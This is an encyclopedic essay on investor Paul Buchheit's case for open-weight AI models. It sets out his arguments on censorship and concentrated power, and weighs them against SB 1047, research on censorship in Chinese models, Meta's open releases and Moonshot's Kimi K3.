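# Paul Buchheit's case for open AI models, and the replies to it

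## Who Paul Buchheit is and how he came to favour open models

Paul Buchheit (born 1977) is an American software engineer and investor who created Gmail and later became a partner at Y Combinator, a firm that funds early-stage start-ups. He argues that people should be free to build and release artificial intelligence (AI) models that anyone can run and change. He fears what he calls "lockdown", a world in which a few institutions decide what AI may say and who may use it. He values open models partly because he believes they protect the freedom to think and speak with the help of AI, and keep the technology's power from being concentrated in governments or a handful of large companies.

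Buchheit posts on X as @paultoo, but he has made his case for open models mainly in two long interviews from 2024. In June he spoke to Mike Solana for the online magazine Pirate Wires, in *Paul Buchheit, Gmail's Architect*. In August he was the first guest on Y Combinator's podcast, Lightcone, in *Gmail Creator Paul Buchheit On AGI, Open Source Models, Freedom*. Both conversations were friendly, and the Lightcone hosts are his fellow partners at Y Combinator. They pressed him on who would pay for open models, but no interviewer asked what should happen when people misuse a model that its maker cannot take back.

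Buchheit studied computer engineering in Cleveland and joined Google in June 1999, when it was a small start-up in Palo Alto. The Social Radars, a podcast about founders, introduces him as employee number 23. He wrote the first version of Google's "did you mean" spelling prompt, built a prototype of its advertising system AdSense, and began work on Gmail in 2001. Google launched Gmail in 2004 with a thousand megabytes of free storage, when rival services offered two or four. He also suggested the company's early motto, "Don't be evil", at a meeting on values in 2000. *The Tech Insurgent's Battle for the Future*, Solana's article from the Pirate Wires conversation, credits the motto jointly to Buchheit and another engineer, Amit Patel.

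Buchheit left Google in 2006 and founded FriendFeed with Bret Taylor. The service gathered people's posts from different social sites into one stream, and Facebook bought it in 2009. A year later he left Facebook for Y Combinator. He also invests his own money in start-ups.

### What he means by "open source"

A trained language model consists largely of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model behaves. Nobody can run the model without them, so arguments about openness are mostly about who gets to hold them.

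The owner of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers reach the model through an app or a paid interface. Anthropic's Claude works this way. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download the model, run it privately and modify it. Buchheit and the Lightcone hosts discuss Meta's Llama as their example. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) also classes the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi as open-weight. He reserves "open source" for models whose makers also publish the training data and code, so that others can study or rebuild the whole model. His examples include OLMo, from the research institute Ai2.

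Few developers go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none comes with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for in its standard definition of open source AI. But Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, the data and the training code.

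Buchheit uses "open source" to mean open weights. When a Lightcone host brought up Meta's release of its weights, he said people should be grateful that Meta was on the right side, and he didn't complain that the training data was missing. The loose usage is harmless for much of his argument, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking permission and can fine-tune it, or train it further, to change what it refuses to do. The usage matters more for his worry about hidden censorship, because someone who has only the weights cannot look up what the developer put into the training data or left out.

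### Linux

Buchheit traces his preference for open systems to the 1990s. In 1995 he was an intern at Microsoft, which was building its own curated alternative to the internet. He told Solana that at a barbecue for the interns, Bill Gates said ordinary people would not want the raw internet with its strange addresses, but something more like a newsstand. Buchheit thought this was obviously wrong, and was thrilled to find that he knew more about the future than the richest man in the world.

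By then he was already using Linux, an operating system whose source code anyone may copy, change and pass on. He got into it in about 1993 and loved that nobody controlled it. Users who dislike one packaged version of Linux can switch to another. They can also fork Linux, which means taking the code and making a rival version, if they dislike Linus Torvalds, the programmer who started the project. Torvalds has influence only over people who choose to follow him.

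Linux also drew Buchheit to Google, which was building on it. He says that Google exists only because of open source. Internet companies at the time bought expensive, highly reliable servers from Sun or HP. Google bought the cheapest computing power it could find, accepted that the machines would fail, and wrote software that kept the service running when they did. That plan would have made no sense if each machine had needed a $2,000 Windows licence. Because Google's engineers had the source code, they could also fix the core of the operating system themselves when it caused problems for Gmail.

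Others made the Linux comparison before him. In *AI's Linux Moment*, the Stanford computer scientist Chris Ré (January 2023) used it to say that open projects were starting to produce large models and datasets that would last and be widely used. Buchheit's point is more political, because what matters to him about Linux is that no one has the power to refuse others permission to use it.

An AI model can be copied in much the same way as an operating system, since whoever downloads it keeps it, but it can't be changed in the same way. A Linux programmer gets the source code, and can read any line and rebuild the system from scratch. A person who downloads Llama gets the finished model, and can train it further but can't read it like a program or rebuild it from scratch.

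A model is also harder to run than ordinary software. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out that a model needs substantial resources for computing, further training, deployment and oversight before it is useful. Only a few organisations can currently provide these, so Tan and colleagues want public institutions to supply them alongside open models. In Buchheit's example, Google could adopt Linux because it ran on the cheapest hardware on the market, but the largest open models do not run on such hardware.

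Kelkar (2026) raises a different worry in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, arguing that the open-source movement set out to free computer users and ended up freeing developers. Buchheit's own story fits this fairly well. Gmail's users cannot patch it the way Google's engineers could patch Linux. Linux freed Google from depending on Microsoft, but Google then became a gatekeeper itself and, by his account, a cautious giant protecting its search monopoly. Google could not close Linux to the next start-up, which is valuable, but still less than the freedom for every individual that Buchheit hopes to get from open AI.

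### Gatekeepers and insurgents

Buchheit uses his own term, "gatekeeper", for people who gain power inside an organisation by making others wait for their approval. In his account, a company with a very profitable business has every reason to protect it, so it rewards employees who prevent embarrassment. Over the years cautious employees rise, while those who like risks learn to keep quiet or leave. In the end, he thinks, the organisation has hardly anyone left who could do something new, and its leaders cannot fix this without firing nearly everyone.

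His best illustration is the checklist that every Google product had to pass before launch. Ambitious people added steps to it because each step gave them a say over other teams' work. The group responsible for widgets, small programs for a personalised home page, got widgets onto the list, and after that no team could launch a product without first making a widget for it.

Buchheit uses "insurgents" to mean people who want to overturn the existing order and will put up with the mess, such as Steve Jobs and Elon Musk. He counts Gmail as an insurgent product because it embarrassed the email administrators who had been explaining why nobody could have more than 30 megabytes. In a free market, he says, insurgents who cannot win inside a company can start another one and replace it, but nobody can do that to a government. The prospect of AI regulation alarms him so much because he sees no ordinary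 way to get around officials and large companies if they become the gatekeepers of AI. He sees open source as a way around them, since they cannot add requirements once people hold their own copies. He calls it "the fundamentally insurgent thing because it's uncontrollable".

Buchheit's account of large companies is persuasive, and he saw one grow from the inside. His argument about AI has a weakness because it explains objections by the motives of the people who raise them, and a gatekeeper's objection can still be right. Buchheit himself once raised a safety objection to somebody else's new product, and nobody would call him a gatekeeper for it. In 1996 Microsoft answered the Java programming language with ActiveX, a system that let web pages download code and run it directly on the user's computer, whereas Java kept such code inside a sealed-off area. Buchheit thought ActiveX put a giant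 security hole in the browser, and he had no patience with the people who wanted to ship it.

Buchheit's cases are also nearly all successes that proved doubters wrong: Gmail, the Macintosh and SpaceX's reusable rockets. A fair test of his theory would need launches that the doubters were right to fear, and he does not look for those. He does grant that a big company needs some gatekeepers, and that Gmail's launch was so chaotic that Google added items to the checklist. But Google could keep repairing Gmail after the launch because it ran on Google's machines, whereas a developer who has published a model's weights cannot repair the copies that other people hold.

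### The founding of OpenAI

By the early 2010s, Buchheit and his colleagues at Y Combinator had begun to take AI seriously after seeing programs learn to win at video games. Around 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the firm, was hearing Musk warn that AI might kill everyone, and suggestions that governments should regulate it. Altman asked Buchheit whether they should push for regulation. Buchheit told Lightcone that he advised against it because he did not trust elected politicians to be wise or far-sighted. He thought it better to build the technology themselves to have some influence over where it went.

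His second motive was concern about Google, which had recently bought the AI laboratory DeepMind. The group at Y Combinator feared that advanced AI would end up locked inside one company. They wanted something more open to the world and, in particular, to the start-ups they funded. They first planned to house the project in a Y Combinator research arm, but it became a separate nonprofit, OpenAI, as Musk grew more involved. Altman raised donations from Musk and others, including Y Combinator co-founders Paul Graham and Jessica Livingston. Buchheit played a modest part, advising Altman and interviewing Ilya Sutskever, one of the early researchers.

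Openness helped OpenAI recruit researchers, who were told that their work would reach the public. By Buchheit's account, Google was much less attractive to them because its staff could not use their image generator to make pictures of people, even internally.

In August 2024, Buchheit said the plan's aim of helping start-ups had been achieved, because about half of the companies Y Combinator was then funding built on OpenAI's technology. But OpenAI's leading models were closed at the time. The start-ups were paying customers, and OpenAI could change the terms or cut them off. Linux gave Google much more control. Buchheit moves between these two kinds of openness without remarking on it, and only the Linux kind supports his claim that open source is beyond anyone's control.

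OpenAI was founded partly to keep AI open, but it later treated openness as one business option among several, which is a reason not to rely on founders' intentions. In October 2022 Altman wrote to the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3, small enough to run on a home computer, before a rival such as Stability did. He reasoned that a release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced part of it on his blog. In an online question session at the end of January 2025, which Willison (2025) also recorded, Altman said he personally thought OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about releasing weights. The company published an open-weight model, gpt-oss, that August.

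### His interests

Y Combinator makes money when its start-ups do well, and many of them build on AI models. They would benefit from cheap models that no supplier can withdraw, and rules that made developers liable for their models might hurt them. Fortune (2024) listed the firm among the critics of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Buchheit also opposed. He worked at Facebook, now Meta, whose Llama models he praises. He and a colleague on the podcast recall that Y Combinator also contributed to the original OpenAI nonprofit. That connection hardly explains a preference for open models, since OpenAI sells access to closed ones.

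Buchheit says that "incentives are everything" and that they predict how an organisation will behave. By that reasoning, Y Combinator partners like him would probably oppose strict AI rules and favour open models, and he does both. But his enthusiasm for Linux goes back to about 1993, some thirteen years before he began investing in start-ups.

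## Open models as a protection against censorship

Buchheit expects people to do much of their thinking with AI. He told Solana that it will be in the tools people use to compose thoughts and communicate, and in the systems that moderate what they post. From this he concludes that "if they lock down AI, they lock down humanity". On Lightcone he called open source a "litmus test" for whether AI is heading towards freedom or central control. He never sets the argument out in steps, but it comes to something like this:

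1. People will compose their thoughts with the help of AI.
2. Whoever sets a model's rules therefore limits what its users can think as well as what they can say.
3. Companies and governments will set such rules for their own ends.
4. An open model lets its users escape those rules.

Few people would now dispute the first premise. Buchheit defends the second by saying that freedom of speech is meaningless to someone who isn't free to compose the ideas. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives him some support. It points out that a social network can only decide whether to carry what a user has written, while a model's developer decides what the model will help the user write, so restrictions affect ordinary tasks such as drafting and translating. They are also harder to notice, because outsiders can find and count deleted posts but only the user sees a refusal.

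Still, "limits what its users can think" is too strong. Someone whose chatbot declines to help with an essay can write it without help or try another chatbot. Liu and colleagues borrow a more accurate term, "friction", from the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who uses it for censorship that makes information harder to get. Friction deters most people, though determined ones can still find the information. That would be enough to support Buchheit's argument if most people relied on a few models with similar rules.

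### COVID-19 and Tiananmen Square

Buchheit's American example of rules that serve their makers is the argument over the origin of COVID-19. The pandemic killed tens of millions of people, he says, and "we weren't allowed to talk about where it came from". In his account, the platforms suppressed the laboratory-leak theory without needing an order, because advertisers such as Disney did not want to appear next to what people had labelled a racist conspiracy theory. He calls this a "network of control", and thinks it broke only because Musk bought Twitter on a whim.

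Part of this is documented. In February 2021 Facebook announced that it would remove claims that the virus was man-made, and it dropped the rule in late May, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin. For more than three months, the world's largest social network banned a claim that nobody had been able to rule out. But the banned claim was narrower than the laboratory-leak theory, since a natural virus can also escape from a laboratory. Outside Facebook, people could still argue for a laboratory leak, as New York magazine had done in a long article that January.

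The extent of the government's responsibility is still disputed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress in August 2024 that senior Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed the company to take down COVID-19 content, but said the decisions were Meta's own. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over such pressure had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether officials had broken the law. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin of the virus.

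The episode shows that a company under pressure will suppress discussion of an unsettled question. But it is weak support for open models, because Facebook controlled what people could post there, not what they could write. An open model could have helped someone draft an article about a laboratory leak in March 2021, but Facebook could still have deleted it. Open models also would not help much if platforms moderate with AI, as Buchheit expects, because the platform chooses which model to use.

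Buchheit's Chinese example is stronger. He says a model built in China has to lie when someone asks about Tiananmen Square, where the army crushed pro-democracy protests in 1989. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, explain that China's 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before opening to the public. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 per cent. None of the five foreign models refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

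About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The gap in refusals between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that weak technology was not the main reason for the gap. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove that the regulations caused it.

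DeepSeek and later Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, showed that a company can censor a model and still make it very capable. Buchheit had concluded otherwise in 2024, when he said that "you can't build a model in that environment" and hoped that censorship would keep China behind.

### Liability and SB 1047

In the United States, Buchheit expects control to come largely through liability. If developers are held legally responsible for whatever users do with a model, he says, they will either stay away from the technology or put "really draconian guardrails" on it. Legal scholars call this effect collateral censorship. An intermediary that can be punished for allowing too much, but not for blocking too much, will block more than the law requires. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused some plain criticism of the government, although they could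 distinguish it from attempts to organise people when asked to classify the two.

The mechanism is plausible, but its effect on speech depends on what developers are liable for. Buchheit was worried about California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Fortune reported that it passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May. The next month Y Combinator published a letter against it, which about 140 AI start-ups also signed, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024). The signatories argued that the people who misuse a model are responsible for that misuse. They warned that a perjury clause could send developers to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", and that a required "kill switch" would hurt open-source AI.

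In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, published on 1 July, Wiener (2024) called the claims about prison and a ban on open releases false. He wrote that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, and a developer who makes an honest mistake about a model has not lied. He also wrote that the duty to be able to shut a model down did not apply once the model had left the developer's possession, and that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer, large or small, under ordinary tort law. The chief legal officer of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) replied that some of Wiener's claims were "inconsistent with a plain reading" of the bill, as Pirate Wires (2024) reported.

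The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed in August, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, along with very expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Wiener's letter said that no publicly released model had yet used that much computing. The bill required developers to write a safety plan before training, test the model before release and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Its examples were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks or crimes by a largely unsupervised model that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

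Buchheit told Solana that enough rules about preventing harm would leave AI unable to discuss anything that somebody had labelled a racist conspiracy theory. Very little in SB 1047 could have had that effect. An official might have stretched the bill's catch-all for "other grave harms" of comparable severity, but hardly far enough to cover an opinion about the origin of a virus.

He was more accurate when he spoke of "unlimited liability". The bill capped the fine for a harmful violation at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation, but it also let the state's Attorney General seek uncapped damages. However, the Attorney General had to show that a developer had broken the bill's rules, many of which required only reasonable care. The Lightcone host Garry Tan brought up criminal liability in the same conversation. The final text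 still required a senior officer to sign a statement of compliance, but that clause did not mention perjury.

Wiener was right that the bill did not ban open models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already noted in its June analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), that the shutdown requirement covered only models that developers controlled. But Wiener also wrote that the bill did "nothing to stifle" open development, which is hard to reconcile with the text. Before releasing a model, a developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor modified copies of it would cause critical harm, and the bill counted removing safeguards as a modification. A company can prevent such changes only by keeping its weights private. If a future Llama model had been dangerous enough, Meta might have had to keep it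 closed.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, for different reasons from Buchheit's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention open source or developers' liability, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Buchheit got the result he wanted, but a law that met Newsom's first objection would have covered more models, including smaller open ones.

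### Censorship built into open weights

China's open-weight models are the hardest test of the claim that open models let users escape censorship rules, because their developers work under such rules.

Running a downloaded model avoids some censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that filters on DeepSeek's servers interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive topics in the company's official app. Those filters don't affect people who run its R1 model on their own machines. But Liu and colleagues point out that every copy of a model keeps the restrictions its developer trained into the weights.

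Liu and colleagues looked for such restrictions in ten models, including open-weight ones. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity on eighteen topics, and made versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. The versions were set in Chinese cities, foreign cities such as Washington and Atlanta, or invented towns. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China, and the gap appeared among open-weight models too. The models were also more likely to refuse to help rally people than to help express an opinion, even when the rally supported the government.

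A broader comparison in the same study was less conclusive. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. With only eight models, chance could easily produce such a difference (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The evidence that Chinese models are especially sensitive about China is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are more cautious about politics in general.

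Developers may add much of the slant late in training, which would make it easier for others to remove. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from neutral, to +2.91, clearly pro-China. But none of the other three Chinese developers' models ended up clearly pro-China, and post-training moved one of them, Yi 1.5, slightly in the opposite direction.

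The best-known attempt to remove censorship from R1 came from Perplexity, an American AI search company. The Decoder reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored answers, and then trained the model further on factual answers. The company called the result *R1 1776*, tested it on more than a thousand examples, and described it as free of Chinese Communist Party censorship.

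*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller version of Perplexity's model. At full precision, the model answered questions on topics sensitive to the Party, but some of the refusals came back when it was compressed to 8 bits, which saves memory by storing each weight less exactly. People often compress models to run them on cheap hardware, so the individuals Buchheit most wants to free could end up using a censored model without knowing it.

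Other results also vary with the copy that researchers test. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China differed clearly from those of a group of mostly Western models, while answers from Amazon's hosted copy did not. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. A second model, distilled from the first (trained on its answers), acknowledged the camps.

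A model's censorship can also vary by language. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An American company that tests the model in English may therefore notice little censorship. The censorship mostly affects readers of Chinese, who probably have the most to gain from an uncensored model.

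A weaker form of Buchheit's claim still holds. Few users can retrain a model as Perplexity did, so most depend on somebody else to do it well. But open weights make it possible for somebody to do it, and for independent researchers to check the work, as Rager and colleagues did. Outsiders studying a closed model usually cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the weights or from a filter. Perplexity's task was also easier in one respect, because China's taboos are well known. A developer's less obvious preferences would be much harder to find, especially when the training data is secret.

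Some bias may come from a model's training data rather than from anyone's rules for it. Fortune (2026) reports research suggesting that China's controlled media may also influence American models in this way, though the researchers did not show that Beijing had deliberately manipulated those models. Publishing the weights of such a model would not remove the bias.

### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

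Buchheit said on Lightcone that open source is "freedom of speech. It's First Amendment." The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government, not private companies, so it could not make Meta publish a model or stop OpenAI from deciding what ChatGPT will discuss. But it might protect developers who publish model weights from a government ban.

The closest precedents concern source code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court reasoned that the order was lawful because it targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A government that wanted to ban the release of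 dangerous model weights would probably make the same argument.

Weights are also harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, which looks much like scientific communication. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) treats weights and source code as separate components of an AI system and warns against carrying over assumptions from open-source software.

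The question could soon reach the courts. In August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). A Chinese company abroad would struggle to claim First Amendment rights, but its American users might have a better case. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it, because Americans had a right to receive it. Yet in January 2025 the Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and accepted the government's concerns about data collection as a sufficient reason. The government could probably defend a ban on a Chinese model more easily by citing cyberattacks than by objecting to the model's answers about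 Tiananmen Square.

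## Open models as a protection against concentrated power

Buchheit's other argument for open models is about who will hold the power that AI creates. He told Lightcone that this power can either go to every individual or collect in the government or a few large technology companies. He thinks the second outcome would be "catastrophic for the human species" because individuals would have so little control over their lives.

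Buchheit uses jobs as an example of why it matters who controls AI. He predicted that by 2033 an AI could watch someone who works entirely over video calls, learn the person's habits and take over the job without colleagues noticing. If a few institutions control that AI, he expects people to start saying that the world doesn't need all these humans. If everyone has it, he says, a child could make an animated series as good as a Pixar film.

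Buchheit also told Solana that people use "democratic" in two senses. A policy can be called democratic because a majority voted for it, or for the president who ordered it, which he compares to a dictatorship of the majority. He prefers the other sense, in which democratising something means making it available to everyone. He says the internet democratised knowledge because people living on a few dollars a day can learn from YouTube how to become electricians. AI could do the same for intelligence, as if everyone suddenly had an IQ of 250 (he said 200 on Lightcone).

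YouTube is an odd example for an advocate of open source, because Google owns it and decides what stays on it. If availability is all that matters, a free chatbot from OpenAI also democratises intelligence. Open weights also mean that nobody can take the model away later, which Buchheit's definition leaves out.

People with the same open model could still have very unequal power, contrary to another assumption behind the picture of a world full of geniuses. A company with a thousand times as many chips can run a thousand times as many copies of the model. Power also comes from things other than intelligence. An insurer can refuse to deal with a patient's AI model, however brilliant it is. The Lightcone host Garry Tan said that a large health insurer was already refusing calls from AI systems that tried to get patients' claims paid.

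### Meta and Llama

Meta was the main sponsor of open models in the summer of 2024. On 23 July it released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and nearly matched the best closed models of the time. In the Lightcone episode released on 10 August, the hosts asked Buchheit whether it was wise to rely on one company. He was grateful to Meta, but thought its motives were partly opportunistic, because it was behind and free models helped it stand out and weaken its competitors. He saw nothing wrong with that, but he wanted a broad coalition in favour of open source so that people would not "bet everything on Facebook saving us".

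Mark Zuckerberg had been fairly frank about these motives in an open letter published with the model. He wrote that Meta does not make its money by selling access to AI, so giving models away does not undercut its revenue. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI the way its apps depend on Apple's phones. Like Buchheit, he argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

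Meta's self-interest made its promise easier to believe, but it also meant Meta could change the policy when its interests changed. Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, and they were poorly received. Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open*, an essay on an investment firm's site, calls Llama 4 "a dud" and mentions reports that Meta then planned to switch to closed models. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta did not publish the weights of its next flagship, Muse Spark, or of the upgrade it announced in July 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*.

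Then the company changed course again. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal computer. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) notes that this was Meta's first open model in more than a year, and that Zuckerberg promised another one soon. Meta published the weights of that next model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the newest model in the Muse Spark series.

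Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. Many developers can use it for free under a licence with "limited commercial terms", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). In *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, Chen (2026) treats the release as a reversal of policy.

Buchheit was right not to count on Meta, which went about sixteen months, from April 2025 to August 2026, without releasing a new open language model. The Llama models that people had already downloaded kept working during that time, as he would expect, but they fell further behind the closed ones.

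### The cost of training

A Lightcone host asked how anyone would get large open models if Zuckerberg changed his mind, since they might cost a billion dollars to train and it was unclear how to earn that back. Buchheit called this an unanswered question and one of his fundamental concerns. He said the expense of training is "inherently centralizing" because few people could ever build a trillion-dollar computer cluster.

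This is a large concession, because it means that the economics of AI push towards the outcome he calls catastrophic, whatever anyone intends. He answered that the law could at least establish people's right to build AI, and that better hardware and algorithms could make training much cheaper, perhaps by orders of magnitude.

He has got a little of the first. In 2025 Montana passed a Right to Compute Act, under which the state may restrict people's lawful use of computers only if it has a compelling reason. The White House, however, considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios. Buchheit expected governments to take control of AI through liability, although he was thinking of liability for developers. In any case, hardly any Montanans could afford the chips to train a rival to GPT-6, even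 though they have the right to build one.

Efficiency has helped more. SiliconANGLE reports that Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. Meta's engineers got it below 20, partly by compressing each weight to four bits, so it runs on a computer with a single consumer graphics card. But Meta trained Muse Glimmer on data generated by its closed Muse Spark models, so the cheap open model depended on Meta's earlier spending on expensive closed ones.

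Large companies can use the same improvements. If a new algorithm halves the cost of training, a start-up can afford a model it couldn't before, but OpenAI can train one twice as large. Efficiency may therefore give many more people good models without changing who has the best ones. Buchheit's second answer works if people mainly need a model that is good enough, but less well if power goes to whoever has the best one.

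### Kimi K3

The best evidence that a smaller company can get close to the frontier is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Moonshot published the model's weights on 27 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as the largest Llama 3.1 model. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026), Nathan Lambert ranked Moonshot third among the world's AI developers, behind Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of Google and Meta, both of which have far more money.

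Moonshot says that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times more efficient to scale up than Kimi K2. The company used this gain to build a larger model, with nearly three times as many parameters as K2, rather than a cheaper one of the same size. Some people who tried K3 complained about the price.

Estimates of how far K3 trails the best closed models vary. Lambert put the gap at three to five months, down from the six to nine that people had been debating. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put it at four months or more, with a best guess of six. He thought K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical use. He warned that a lag of a few months matters more than it used to because AI now improves much faster.

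Moonshot could do this cheaply partly because it was following others. Lambert points out that catching up costs less than finding the next big advance. He thinks distillation, or training on another model's answers, contributed little to K3. Mowshowitz thinks copying from Anthropic's Claude clearly helped, though it was far from the only factor. If the closed companies stopped spending, Moonshot's progress might therefore become slower and more expensive.

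Moonshot also depends on American chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, in Scientific American, quotes an analyst who said Chinese laboratories talk about the resulting shortage "all the time". Lambert had heard that they still get a meaningful amount of computing power for training by evading the controls. When K3 came out, Moonshot had so little spare capacity that it paused new subscriptions. The analyst thinks the shortage makes open weights more attractive, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips. American export controls may therefore have encouraged the release of one of the most powerful open models, while also giving the US government some influence over when the next one arrives.

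The Chinese government also has influence. In the week K3 was announced, President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI. Mowshowitz expects the government to clamp down as soon as it decides that open releases have become too dangerous. Both governments can affect whether there will be a K4, though neither can recall the copies of K3 that people already have.

K3 also puts two of Buchheit's aims in conflict. He wants powerful AI to be available to everyone, but he told Lightcone that it would not be good for Americans if China had "the super AI". He also said that one reason to build AI in the United States was to keep it away from authoritarian systems.

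### Who can run it

Buchheit wants individuals to have this power, but few of them own a computer that could run K3. At four bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the actual download size as 1.56 terabytes. A good laptop might have 64 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 25 of them, linked together, just to hold the model.

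For each token, or piece of a word, K3 picks 16 of its 896 "experts", which are separate groups of weights. According to Latent Space, a newsletter on AI, it uses about 104 billion weights per token, less than 4 per cent of the total. This saves a great deal of computation but very little memory, because the next token may need different experts and the computer has to keep them all available.

Smaller models are more practical. Meta says that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which a small business or a rich enthusiast could afford. K3 would need four of these machines.

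Most people who want to use K3 will therefore rent it. On the day the weights came out, Willison counted seven companies offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so competition had not yet lowered the price. It may never lower it much, because computing accounts for a large part of the price. But a customer turned away by one host can use the same model through another, which is impossible with a closed model whose owner is the only supplier. For most people, the protection is this choice of hosts, which is worth having but falls short of Buchheit's vision of every person owning the technology.

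K3's licence weakens even this protection a little. Unlike Linux's licence, it requires companies that sell access to AI models and take in more than $20 million over twelve months, counting their affiliates, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The rule doesn't affect people who run the model at home, but it gives Moonshot some control over the largest hosts.

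### Whether openness helps the largest companies

Some critics doubt that open models spread power at all. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, argue that only a few large corporations have the resources to build a large model from scratch and run it for millions of people. Publishing a model does not give others those resources. It may even strengthen the company that publishes it, because outside developers improve the model for free and build their tools around it, which helps make it the standard. Widder and colleagues add that large companies invoke openness to argue for exemptions from regulation. They accept that fair competition would require open AI, but deny that open AI would be enough.

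Muse Spark Open illustrates their point. Developers can download it from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Meta encourages them to modify it with PyTorch, a programming framework that Meta created. A start-up that leaves OpenAI for an open model may well pay Microsoft for the computers to run it.

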